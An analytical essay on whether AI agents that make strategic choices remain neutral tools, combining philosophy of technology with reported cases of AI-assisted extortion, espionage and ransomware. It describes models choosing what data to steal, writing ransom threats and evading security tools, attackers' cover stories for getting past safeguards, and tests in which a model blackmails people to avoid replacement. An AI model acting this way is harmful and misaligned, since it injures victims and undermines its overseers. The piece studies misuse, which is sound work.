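# Is an AI system that makes strategic choices for its user still a neutral tool?

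## What the neutral-tool view claims

The neutral-tool view is the everyday position that a technology is only an instrument, and that moral judgment applies only to the choices of the person using it. A person who holds this view would praise someone who uses a knife to peel an orange for a starving person and condemn someone who uses it to kill an innocent person, but would not judge the knife itself. The American National Rifle Association makes the same argument about firearms with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Many people think the point is too obvious to need a defence. *Technology and Neutrality* (Sybren Heyndels, 2023) cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who reportedly compared technology to a hammer that can build a house or crush a skull. It also cites the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS began as a means of launching nuclear missiles and now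 helps deliver pizzas.

Most philosophers of technology reject the view, but it persists among engineers and scientists, some of whom use it to defend unrestricted research. Philip Ball remarks in *The dangerous myth of 'neutral' technology* that it suits researchers who want to work on an attractive problem without worrying about the ethics. The view is also used in politics. Andrew Feenberg notes in *On Guns and other Devices* that the NRA goes straight from the innocence of the gun to the conclusion that there should be no gun control.

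Some AI systems strain the neutral-tool view in a new way because they make choices that a tool's user normally makes. An AI agent is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate text) running in a loop with software tools. The user states a goal, the model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is done. The user can leave many decisions to the model. In 2025, for example, an extortionist let an AI model decide which data to steal and how to pressure the victims. A model can also decline all or part of a task, which developers call a refusal. The philosophical debate about neutrality developed around tools like hammers, which neither make choices nor refuse tasks.

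### Pitt's argument

Explicit defences of neutrality are rare in philosophy. The best known comes from Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech, who in 2014 published a chapter with the title "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". His thesis is that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". By a value he means an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, by a person or a group, that motivates action. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

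1. An artefact holds values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either hold no values at all or hold them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues mostly for the second premise, and much of that argument concerns the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that the city planner Robert Moses deliberately designed the overpasses there too low for buses, which kept black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. (Historians dispute the story, but both sides of the neutrality debate still use it.) Pitt asks where on the blueprint the racism is. Someone who points to the arrow giving the height of the overpass has pointed to one number among many in the drawing, such as the depth of the roadbed.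 In the finished bridge, Pitt sees bricks and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. On Pitt's view, any racist intentions Moses had were states of Moses's mind.

Pitt also makes what *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024) calls the "too many values" argument. An artefact results from many people's decisions, and each decision weighs several values. If values passed from decisions into things, every artefact would hold many values, some contradicting others. Pitt's example is the football stadium at his own university. The president values it for the prestige it brings, the players value it as a step towards a professional career, and someone else may think that a campus shouldn't have a stadium at all. Picking one of these as the stadium's value would be arbitrary. Pitt puts more weight on this argument than on his denial that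 artefacts hold values. Even if they did, he argues, they would hold so many that saying so would tell us nothing significant. The conclusion uses the word "trivial" because, for Pitt, people weigh values in everything they decide, and a bridge is value-laden only in the way that any decision is.

He also suspects that people who find values in machines want something other than themselves to blame. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes. In his view, people choose what to use them for.

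### Miller's reply and Heyndels's restatement

Miller objects to the first premise, arguing that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. A blind woman may value excellence in archery, and collect memorabilia of great archers, without being able to recognise a good archer. Some values in artefacts are effective because people overlook them. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never notice. Miller also rejects Pitt's definition of a value as a motivating endorsement. Only something with a mind can have such an endorsement, so the definition alone would settle the argument in Pitt's favour, which Pitt had said he did not want. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others.

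Miller challenges the second premise with a test. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The bench seems to pass, but the last condition is the hardest to establish, since a city council could reply that the bars are armrests for people who have trouble standing up. Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that an artefact, unlike a decision, can keep its effect after people change their minds, until someone physically removes it. Attitudes to race in America changed enormously after Moses built his parkways, but the bridges (if Winner's account is right) kept blocking buses.

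Miller thinks the dispute has practical consequences, and takes his main example from the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. Unlike ordinary crematoria, the furnaces there had extra chambers to speed up the burning and no way to keep the ashes of different bodies separate. An engineer deciding whether to build such a furnace must weigh its possible good uses against the bad if it is neutral, but not if it is evil by design. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters, and later admitted that he had exploited the indifference of technicians who thought their work morally neutral.

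Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller argues against him badly. Because Pitt says that artefacts *cannot* embody values, Heyndels states the thesis as a claim of necessity: "Necessarily, technological artifacts do not embody moral values." A single possible counterexample would refute this claim, so a critic can accept that most hammers are neutral. Heyndels thinks Miller's archery example fails because sight is only one way of learning about the world empirically, and because a value that one person cannot detect may be plain to another. For example, a programmer may be able to tell from a social network's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, even though someone who cannot program could not. He thinks the example of the unnoticed bench fails too, because people can still identify a value when doing so is hard.

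Heyndels's own objection is that Pitt's questions about colour and weight make sense only if an artefact is nothing more than a physical object, when artefacts also have functions. A hammer can be a bad hammer, and nobody could learn that from a list of its mass, shape and position. Researchers routinely identify functions empirically, as biologists do for hearts, sociologists do for totem poles that strengthen a group without anyone intending it, and historians do when they search the archives for what Moses intended. Once we know an artefact's function, we can work out its moral value. Sea dikes exist to protect people from floods, and people mainly use them for that; gas chambers existed to kill. People can also use an artefact in ways its designer did not intend. On most accounts Alfred Nobel did not mean dynamite for killing people, yet its usefulness for killing helps explain why people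 kept making it. A device can also do harm that nobody intended, like the HP camera that in 2009 tracked a white woman's face but failed to track a black man's.

The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Heyndels accepts that the moral values of artefacts derive from what people intend or culpably fail to notice. Pitt could accept every archival finding about Moses and still say that the intention belonged to Moses. If "the bridge embodies racism" means that racist aims explain its height and that the height still keeps bus passengers from the beach, Pitt has no evident ground for denying it except that he finds it trivial. Miller's point that concrete outlasts its builders is a good answer to that objection. Costa and Andrade suggest that we may not need the word "value". A chair thrown in a fight is still for sitting on, because function differs from use, and critics can judge the purpose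 of a death camp without first settling whether buildings hold values.

### Morrow on what an option costs

David Morrow focuses on users' conduct rather than designers' aims. In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (2013), he treats neutrality as a claim about consequences, namely that a new technology can do more harm than good only if people have "vicious" preferences, meaning preferences that deserve condemnation in themselves, or if decent users act out of ignorance. This version is generous to defenders of neutrality, because even the gas chambers count as neutral under it. Nobody would have built them if there were no vicious people.

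Morrow then borrows a simple model from economics. An invention lowers the cost of reaching some goal, where cost includes time, effort and emotional strain as well as money. People choose the option that gives them the most after subtracting its cost. His example is Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose, for illustration, that a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a community theatre show is worth 6, and each hour of travel has a cost of 1. The six-hour round trip leaves Broadway at 10 − 6 = 4, so she stays local. A fast train cuts the round trip to two hours, which raises Broadway to 10 − 2 = 8, so she goes. The train has changed her choice without forcing her or altering her tastes or psychology.

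Iris does no harm, but the same mechanism can. Fishing crews with traditional gear find it difficult to empty a large fishery, but industrial gear makes it easy. Once enough crews exceed their share, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish, and the stock collapses even though each crew is doing something ordinary. In another of Morrow's examples, television makes an evening at home so immediately rewarding that people drop pursuits that would have done them more good in the long run.

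One objection is that greed and impatience are vices, so bad preferences cause the damage after all. Morrow answers that morality does not demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. If these failings are vices, they are so common that blaming them is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the human body's susceptibility to it. John Danaher (2017), a legal scholar, is only half persuaded. In a blog post about the paper, republished by the technology-ethics institute IEET, he suggests that a fisherman who understands how overfishing works and overfishes anyway deserves some blame. He adds that the mechanism works in both directions, since technology can also make it cheaper to monitor a fishing quota.

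Morrow sketches an extension that fits crime better than the fishing fleet example does. In it, a person has some preference for a wrongful act but also a conscience, which the model represents as a penalty subtracted from the act's rewards. She behaves well as long as the penalty is large enough to make honesty the better option. An invention that makes the wrongful act easier or more rewarding can lead her to commit it, even though her conscience is as strong as before.

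Pitt still defends his view, and he and Morrow returned to the question in a pair of chapters in 2023. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, side with Pitt, arguing that Morrow's observations about behaviour do not show that a technology has value in itself. The criticism is fair, since a train does not become good or bad by filling theatres on Broadway. But Morrow's argument can still hold, because in 2013 he was arguing against the idea that whenever a technology does harm, some user's bad motives or ignorance must explain it.

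### What "responsible" can mean

Morrow insists that his question is about moral responsibility, not causes. The word "responsible" has at least four senses, which a road accident can illustrate. If a factory flaw makes a car's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a cyclist, the driver is causally responsible because her driving helped bring about the injury. She is not morally to blame if she had the car serviced and could not have known of the flaw. Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment, and in many countries the manufacturer must compensate the cyclist even if nobody at the factory was careless. The manufacturer also has a forward-looking duty to recall the other cars before their brakes fail too, whoever was to blame for the first accident.

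The gun slogan is appealing partly because it shifts between these meanings. "Guns don't kill people" is false as a statement about causes, since the gun is part of what caused the death, but true and uncontroversial as a statement about blame. The NRA's conclusion that there should be no gun control is about forward-looking duties, especially those of legislators, and it does not follow from the fact that the gunman is to blame. Luciano Floridi, in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024), accuses defenders of neutrality of trying to shift all responsibility from designers and producers onto users. Miller similarly replies to Pitt that if some people blame machines to excuse themselves, arms companies call their products neutral tools for the same reason.

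People who reject neutrality must still work out what obligations makers have. Morrow points out that inventors can rarely foresee how people will use an invention decades later, combined with others that do not yet exist, and that the threat of punishment for other people's misuse would deter reasonable engineers. He considers these reasons serious but not decisive.

### Four claims in one

The neutral-tool view combines four claims that people can accept or reject separately. The division is this report's own.

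- The *value-neutrality claim*: the artefact itself has no moral value; only its uses do.
- The *passivity claim*: a tool carries out its user's decisions and adds none of its own.
- The *user-responsibility claim*: the user alone is responsible, in the sense of being to blame, for what he or she does with the tool.
- The *obedient-design claim*: a maker should let the tool do whatever its user asks and leave misuse to the law.

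Pitt and his critics argue mainly about value-neutrality. They can largely take passivity for granted, as anyone would whose examples are bridges and stadiums.

A user can be fully responsible for harm done with a tool that is not value-neutral. Landmines are designed to maim whoever steps on them, so by Heyndels's standard they embody a bad value. An officer who lays them on a path that villagers use is still fully responsible for the injuries and cannot pass any of the blame to the mines. He may not be the only person responsible, since a dealer who sold him the mines knowing his plan would also be to blame, without reducing the officer's share. Others can share the blame even when the tool is neutral. A kitchen knife is about as neutral as an artefact can be, yet a shopkeeper who sells one to a customer who has just announced whom he means to stab is partly to blame for the stabbing. Pitt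 himself does not seem to hold the strict user-responsibility claim. On Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi's summary, he assigns moral responsibility both to users and to the societies and institutions that select, deploy and regulate technologies.

Passivity is just as easy to separate from the view's other claims. The bench with bars makes no decisions, yet it is value-laden. A satellite navigation system selects a route the driver never thought about, so it contributes something of its own, at least in a modest sense. But a driver who follows it across a school playground is still to blame.

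The obedient-design claim is about duty, and showing who is to blame is not enough to establish it. Hardly anyone thinks the carmaker shares the guilt when a drunk driver kills someone, yet many of the same people would welcome a lock that keeps the engine off if the driver fails a breath test. Morrow's remarks on foresight also suggest that one can deny that technology is neutral and still favour leaving inventors mostly free.

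*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues against value-neutrality with cases such as "ethical prompting", in which someone gives a language model written instructions to follow particular ethical values. A developer can meet Pitt's demand to see the value by pointing to those instructions, though Pitt could reply that they record what their author endorses. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also gives up value-neutrality, tracing the value tendencies in models' answers to patterns in their training data, but it keeps blame with people. It denies that models are moral agents (beings that can understand moral reasons, act on them and deserve blame) and warns that treating them as moral agents risks assigning responsibility to machines.

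The claim that the tool is passive is harder to defend. *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator* (2026) describes a passive tool as one that rigidly translates signal A into command B, and contrasts it with language models, which interpret ambiguous input, compose new content and behave somewhat unpredictably. Unpredictability is weak evidence against passivity, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable. Interpretation is stronger evidence, because when a request leaves something open, the model fills the gap with something that did not come from the user and may have come from the manufacturer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), whose subtitle reports that some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies, uses "neutrality" in a further sense, to describe whether a technology serves its user's goals or its manufacturer's. A model that slants its answers in a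 company's favour adds something the user did not request, but this does not show that the model has purposes of its own.

How much a tool contributes also depends on the kind of choice it makes. A goal is what someone wants, such as money. Strategic choices determine whom to target, what to take and how to apply pressure, while tactical choices determine how to carry out each technical step. A navigation system makes tactical choices for a driver who has already picked the destination, whereas an AI agent can make strategic ones.

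### If technology had agency

Danaher explained in 2017 why neutrality has seemed so plausible for so long. For most of history, a technology could affect the world only if human beings conceived it, made it and used it. Some human always shared in the praise or blame, so people easily came to assume that humans deserved all of it. Danaher saw one obvious way that neutrality could become doubtful, which was for technology itself to have agency, meaning that it "develops its own preferences and values, and acts to pursue them". He thought of the technology of the time that "we are almost there, but not quite".

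Danaher's condition has two parts, and an AI agent that picks an extortionist's victims may meet only one of them. It acts in the world over many steps and makes strategic choices, but it is the extortionist who wants the money. Danaher did not say whether a machine that chooses the means to someone else's end is still neutral. Heyndels allows that human creations might one day become full members of the moral community, but insists that until then humans are the proper targets of blame. Whether a system that makes strategic choices for its user is still a neutral tool therefore depends on how much it really decides, and on whether that changes who must answer for the result.

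## What the model decided in the extortion campaign

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed the extortion campaign in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) and labelled it GTG-2002. The extortionist used Claude Code, an AI agent that programmers run from the command line to write and execute code. Anthropic estimates that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

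The extortionist copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, whereas most ransomware locks the files so that the criminals can sell the key. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic writes elsewhere in its report that some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts. It did not report whether any victim paid.

### What the user fixed and what the user left open

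Claude Code users can keep standing instructions in a file, which the program supplies to the model in every session. The extortionist's file contained a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester working for companies under support contracts. It also contained preferred attack methods, a scheme for ranking targets and a request to communicate in Russian. Security firms do break into their clients' networks with permission, so the cover story gave an innocent explanation for much of the technical work, but it could not explain a ransom note with a deadline.

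The extortionist set the goal, which was to make money. In Anthropic's illustrative summary of the exchanges, the user wants to break into companies, collect confidential records, make money from the access and move on to the next victim. The strategic choices were which organisations to attack, which files to copy, how much to demand and what to threaten. The tactical choices were how to get into each network and how to avoid detection by security software.

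The line between strategic and tactical choices can blur, but a rough test is that a choice is strategic if a different one would have changed who was harmed or how. Suppose one victim was a hospital. Claude's choice of how to enter the network would be tactical, because the patients would have been no better off if it had got in another way and copied the same records. Its choice of what to copy would be strategic, because copying the payroll instead would have exposed the staff and spared the patients.

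Anthropic attributes many of the strategic choices to Claude. The company says the model chose which data to copy and analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's finances and number of employees and made threats based on the regulations of the victim's industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours and penalties that increased in steps.

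Claude also produced "profit plans", which listed ways to turn a victim's data into money. Anthropic's example concerns an organisation that depends on donors. The first option is to demand payment from the organisation by threatening to disclose salaries, sell the donors' details and report the organisation to regulators. The second is to sell the data. The third is to approach major donors individually and threaten to disclose their donations. The fourth combines the other three. Claude ended the plan by recommending that the extortionist start with the organisation. The third option is a clear case of a strategic choice, since it would add a new group of victims who were involved only because they had given money.

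### How far the model really decided

The passivity claim holds that a tool adds no decisions of its own. For this claim, a model makes a decision if the user leaves a question open, the model's output answers it, and the answer takes effect without a person reconsidering it. In the GTG-2002 case, there is good evidence on the first two conditions for some choices, but for nearly all choices there is little evidence about whether a person reconsidered the model's answer.

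Anthropic wrote in August that the user's file was "simply a preferential guide" and that Claude still made both tactical and strategic decisions. But a file that includes a scheme for ranking targets sets a rule for choosing victims, even if it doesn't name them. Claude scanned thousands of network entry points for weaknesses, and the extortionist attacked organisations that such searches showed to be vulnerable. The choice of victims therefore seems to have depended on the user's rule, the model's search and which organisations happened to be vulnerable.

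The user may also have directed some of the decisions about which data to take. In another of Anthropic's illustrations, the user asks for citizens' records from a government financial institution and has already abandoned several commercial targets. There is a stronger case that Claude decided the ransom sums and the wording of the threats, because these depended on details in the stolen files that the user may never have read.

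A profit plan lists options and recommends one, so it is normally written for someone who is about to choose. The extortionist may have studied each plan and halved the sum, or may have sent Claude's notes without reading them. Even if the extortionist approved every choice, the model would still have played a part in making it. A person who picks from four options has usually not thought of a fifth, and if Claude was the first to suggest pressuring the donors, that idea came from the model.

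Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described human involvement in the earlier operations in stronger terms, saying that "humans were very much still in the loop", directing them. The two reports differ in emphasis, and Anthropic had reason to stress what was new in each case. The August report was about an AI agent that carried out attacks instead of merely giving advice, and the November report was about a campaign in which people intervened much less than before. Both descriptions can be true, because an extortionist can direct an operation by choosing a victim, asking for a plan and telling the agent to proceed, while knowing very little about how the agent arrived at the sum in the ransom note.

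Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published documents, because the instructions, summaries, plan and ransom note that Anthropic printed are simulations. Anthropic acknowledges in the November report that it can see only how people use Claude. If the extortionist rewrote a note in a text editor, consulted a partner or bargained with a victim by email, Anthropic would probably not know. The safest reading is that Claude supplied strategic content that the user had not specified, and that nobody has shown how much of it the user checked. This makes the passivity claim false in this case, but it does not show that the model ran the operation.

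### An espionage campaign in which people approved each stage

The November report describes a different operation, GTG-1002, which Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, and their software divided each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

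Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets. Claude then examined each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to break in. People also authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network. In Anthropic's account, people made the final decisions about what to take and keep, though Claude had some influence on these because it sorted the stolen material by its value as intelligence.

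The percentage measures effort, and a small share of the effort can include all the most important decisions. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Ten minutes out of a little over four hours is about 4 per cent of the time, but in those minutes the operator decided whether the break-in would happen. The operators also had reason to keep checking Claude's work, since it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery.

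As Anthropic says, GTG-1002 was an escalation from the extortion campaign in how much work the AI did without help, but the extortion campaign seems to have left more of the strategy to the model. A spy agency usually knows what it wants to learn and from whom, while an extortionist who only wants money need not care which files bring it in, and so has less reason to choose them personally.

### JadePuffer and the missing human

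In July 2026, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described what the security company Sysdig considered the first documented ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish. The attack began on a server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and moved on to its real target, a company's production database server. There, an AI agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

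Sysdig inferred the model's role from the code it captured, without observing the model itself. The agent sent more than 600 pieces of code, many with comments explaining their purpose in ordinary language. When a login failed, the agent sent a correct and fairly complicated fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person could have diagnosed the fault and written the code. Some comments concerned strategy. In one, the agent described a list of databases to delete as "High-ROI" (high return on investment), and in another it singled out a database for deletion because of its size, which was the largest.

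News coverage emphasised the absence of people. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, wrote that a language model had planned, executed and adapted the entire operation. According to the article's headline, there had been no human at the keyboard. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, was a little more careful and attributed to Sysdig the claim that a model had "completely driven" the campaign.

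Michael Clark, who leads Sysdig's threat research and wrote its report, then described a larger human role. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, he said a person had chosen the victim, set up the operation, provided its servers and pointed it at its target. The agent also logged in to the victim's database with an administrator's password that Sysdig had not seen it steal, which CyberScoop takes as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. In the same interview, Clark maintained that the model's own decisions had driven the attack "end-to-end". Clark's two statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" refers to what happened after a person had chosen the victim.

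It is harder to say who decided what to destroy and how to demand payment, because Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions to the agent. Sysdig also could not tell whether the model reproduced the ransom note's Bitcoin address from its training data or the operator supplied it. The address is a common example in documentation for Bitcoin developers, but it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins. The agent also generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. This was a serious mistake if the operator wanted companies to keep paying ransoms, and it suggests that nobody reviewed that step before it took effect.

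A second attack followed within weeks. In *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, Mascellino (2026) reports that the operation returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built program that encrypts about 180 kinds of file, many of them parts of AI models or their training data. When the program failed to download, the agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes and found another way to deliver it. This was impressive tactical work, but the program already contained the list of file types to attack, which an operator could extend for each campaign. Whoever wrote that list had made much of the strategic choice before the download failed.

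### Later cases and a pattern

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases show that people divide the work between themselves and a model in different ways, but Anthropic picked them because they were notable, so they do not show how often criminals hand decisions to a model.

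GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rebuilt the software until it went undetected. The agents were highly autonomous in tactical matters, but according to Anthropic, the human operators made every individual targeting decision themselves.

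GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it. The affiliates often gave the AI a general aim, such as retrieving data from many targets, and left it to examine each system and write and run the necessary programs. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking login tokens (digital passes that give access to an account) from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. An operator might not understand a victim's systems well enough to find the valuable data. The operator's instruction may then be little more than "find something worth stealing", and the agent makes a strategic choice when it decides what is worth stealing.

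Even the choice of targets can be partly automatic. In GTG-10007, an espionage operation that Anthropic traced to Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, the operators told their agents which sectors to search, and each round of searching added targets for the next. Thirteen other agents collected publicly available material on a schedule, including while the operators were away. The operators, two of whom were undergraduates, focused their hands-on break-ins on victims in China, but their agents also searched abroad.

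Two further cases were among the more autonomous that Anthropic described. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, kept a file for each target that defined what the agents should attack, then let some of them test for weaknesses and exploit them without supervision. One campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable website exposing people linked to a political movement. The activist's goal was political, but much as in the criminal cases, a person supplied the purpose and agents did work that would once have needed a team.

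Anthropic concludes that people have generally kept "the decisions that matter most to them", especially choosing targets, making money from what they find and reviewing results. This fits most of these cases, but the GTG-2002 profit plans are a partial exception, because there the model worked on how to make money as well as how to break in. Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are separate, since people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Agents also reduce the labour each attack requires, which makes more victims worth attacking. This is Morrow's mechanism applied to crime, and it can affect who gets hurt even when a person chooses every target.

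In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender published a more recent example, an attack on a school in Britain. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu uses the timing of the attacker's commands to infer how a person and a model divided the work. After a failure, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether it changed one detail or rewrote the whole command, but moving on to a new task took minutes. The pattern suggests that a person chose each next step and a model handled the retries. Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, though, and does not rule out that a person was copying text back and forth between the model and the school's network.

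The table gives the most plausible division of choices in each case. The third and fourth columns both concern strategic choices.

| Case | Goal | Whom to target | What to take and how to press | Tactical choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 (extortion) | User | User's ranking scheme and model's search | Largely the model; extent of user's review unknown | Mostly the model, with methods the user preferred |
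| GTG-1002 (espionage) | People | People | Model sorted material; people approved what to take | Model did 80–90% of the work |
| JadePuffer, first attack (ransomware) | Person | Person | Apparently the model, under unknown instructions | Model |
| GTG-20006 (espionage) | People | People, one target at a time | Model extracted and organised data under people's direction | Mostly the model |
| GTG-50014 (data theft and extortion) | People | People, sometimes in broad terms | Model often located valuable data; people handled the extortion | Mostly the model |
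| GTG-10007 (espionage) | People | People chose sectors; automated searches added targets | Model collected and scored material; people used the results | Model in automated searches; both in break-ins |
| GTG-50020 (theft and extortion) | Person | Person | Person sought payment; agents gathered passwords and findings | Mostly the model |
| GTG-50029 (political activism) | Person | Person | Person directed the theft and published the data | Both, with agents doing much of the work |
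| British school (ransomware) | Person | Presumably a person | Unknown | Apparently a person for each new step, a model for retries |

In every row, a person supplied the goal. The fourth column varies most and is the hardest for outsiders to check, because its entries depend on private instructions and on whether anyone read the model's work before using it.

### Blackmail for a user and blackmail for the model's own ends

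In GTG-2002, the user asked for extortion and stood to collect the ransom, while Claude worked out which threats would be most effective and how much money to ask for. The campaign differs from researchers' tests in which a model resorts to blackmail without being asked, for an end of its own, such as preventing a company from replacing it. In those tests, the threat works against people the model is supposed to serve.

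The test results therefore do not show that Claude had its own purposes in the extortion campaign, and the campaign is not evidence that models blackmail people without being told to. The agents working for GTG-10007 kept collecting material while their owners were away, but they were following the owners' schedule. JadePuffer's discarded key comes closest to a conflict between an agent and its user, because it left the criminal with nothing to sell. A mistake explains this better than a rival purpose, since an agent that wanted the ransom for itself would also have needed the key.

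## Whether a system that chooses the means is an agent

Someone who regards AI models as neutral tools could accept everything Anthropic reported about the extortion campaign and still call Claude passive. On this reply, the extortionist made the only real decision by setting out to extort money, and the model filled in the details, much as a printer places the dots that make up a letter. But a letter's author has already fixed where the ink must go, and the extortionist had not fixed the threat. The argument against the passivity claim starts from that difference:

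1. The extortionist's instructions left many acts open. A demand for money could rest on a threat to publish salaries, to alert a regulator or to write to donors.
2. Something had to settle which of these acts would happen.
3. The extortionist did not settle it, at least where the model's proposals took effect unread.
4. The model settled it by comparing the options in the light of facts about the victim, such as its finances and the rules of its industry.
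5. To settle which of several acts will happen by comparing them in the light of facts and a goal is to make a decision.
6. So the model contributed a decision that the extortionist had not made.

If the extortionist did review every threat, only a weaker version of the argument holds, one about what the model recommended. Philosophically, the argument depends mostly on step 5, which requires a comparison of options. Step 5 includes this requirement because a tossed coin can also answer an open question and have its answer take effect, yet nobody thinks the coin has decided anything. We can test step 5 by checking what else would count as deciding under it.

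### From a thermostat to a hired hacker

A thermostat responds to the temperature and works towards something like a goal. But an owner who sets it to 20 degrees has already decided what it will do at every temperature, and could write the whole policy in one sentence. When the boiler starts at three in the morning, the thermostat is carrying out that policy.

A homing missile has more to work out, because nobody can write down its path in advance. But the pilot has already chosen the target and the kind of harm, so the missile only has to steer. If a decoy flare draws it away, we say that it missed, not that it preferred the flare. A weapon that selected its own targets would be different. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks this capacity distinguishes autonomous weapons from earlier ones.

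A chess engine compares possible moves and the replies to them, then plays the move that scores best, which its owner often could not have found. Philosophers disagree about whether this is choosing. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) would call a system a chooser only if that description explains its behaviour better than a mechanical one. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because we can describe it equally well as a rule that assigns one next move to each position. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) counts the Go program AlphaGo Zero as an agent, because some of its internal states represent the board and others direct it towards winning.

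Köhler has the better case. There are more than 10^40 legal chess positions, so nobody could write the rule out as a table. The only short way to state it is "play the move with the highest score", and the score measures progress towards winning, so the rule still depends on the goal. List acknowledges this reply in a footnote. A chess engine still differs greatly from the extortion case, because the rules of chess supply its options and nothing outside the board can affect its play.

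A guard dog wants things for itself, such as food and praise, and it may ignore a command because it is more interested in a squirrel. It also decides on the spot whom to bite. But it cannot understand that biting a postman is wrong, so we blame the owner who left the gate open.

Suppose a client tells a hired hacker to get money out of a charity and says nothing more. The hacker reads the files, works out whom the charity depends on, compares possible threats and recommends one. Anyone would say the hacker chose the threat. The hacker also wants the fee, knows the threat is wrong and could turn the job down for that reason, so we blame both the hacker and the client.

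These cases differ in whether a person has already decided what will happen, whether the system compares options, whether it has goals of its own and whether it understands moral reasons. The passivity claim depends only on the first two. A hired hacker who, after a brain injury, cared nothing for the fee and had no grasp of right and wrong would still decide which threat to make. The model in the extortion campaign was closer to this hacker than to a thermostat, because nobody had decided the threats in advance and the model drew its options from an organisation's records.

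### Minimal and moral agents

Köhler calls the injured hacker's kind of agent a minimal agent, one that can act but lacks the capacities needed to be responsible for its actions. His standard examples are animals and young children. A moral agent has those capacities, as ordinary adults do.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent at all, which he calls intentional agency:

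- The agent has states that represent how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and goes to get it meets all three conditions. On the face of it, the model in the extortion campaign did too. It had information about a victim's finances, was working towards a payment, and ran commands and wrote notes that served that goal.

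For an agent to deserve blame, List also requires that it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, that it has or can get the information it needs to judge them, and that it controls which option it takes. A dog that fetches a stick is an intentional agent, but it can't make the moral judgements that blame requires.

Philosophers give three main answers to the question of who acts when a person uses such a system. The system may be an instrument or stand-in for people, an agent that does not deserve blame, or something that acts jointly with a person.

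### An instrument or stand-in

In *Computer systems*, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2006) defends the instrument answer. She sets out five conditions for moral action: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the mental states cause the behaviour; the behaviour has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. She thinks computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. She argues that even if a computer's internal states counted as mental, it would have no intention to act, because such intentions come from freedom. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John freely formed the intention to act.

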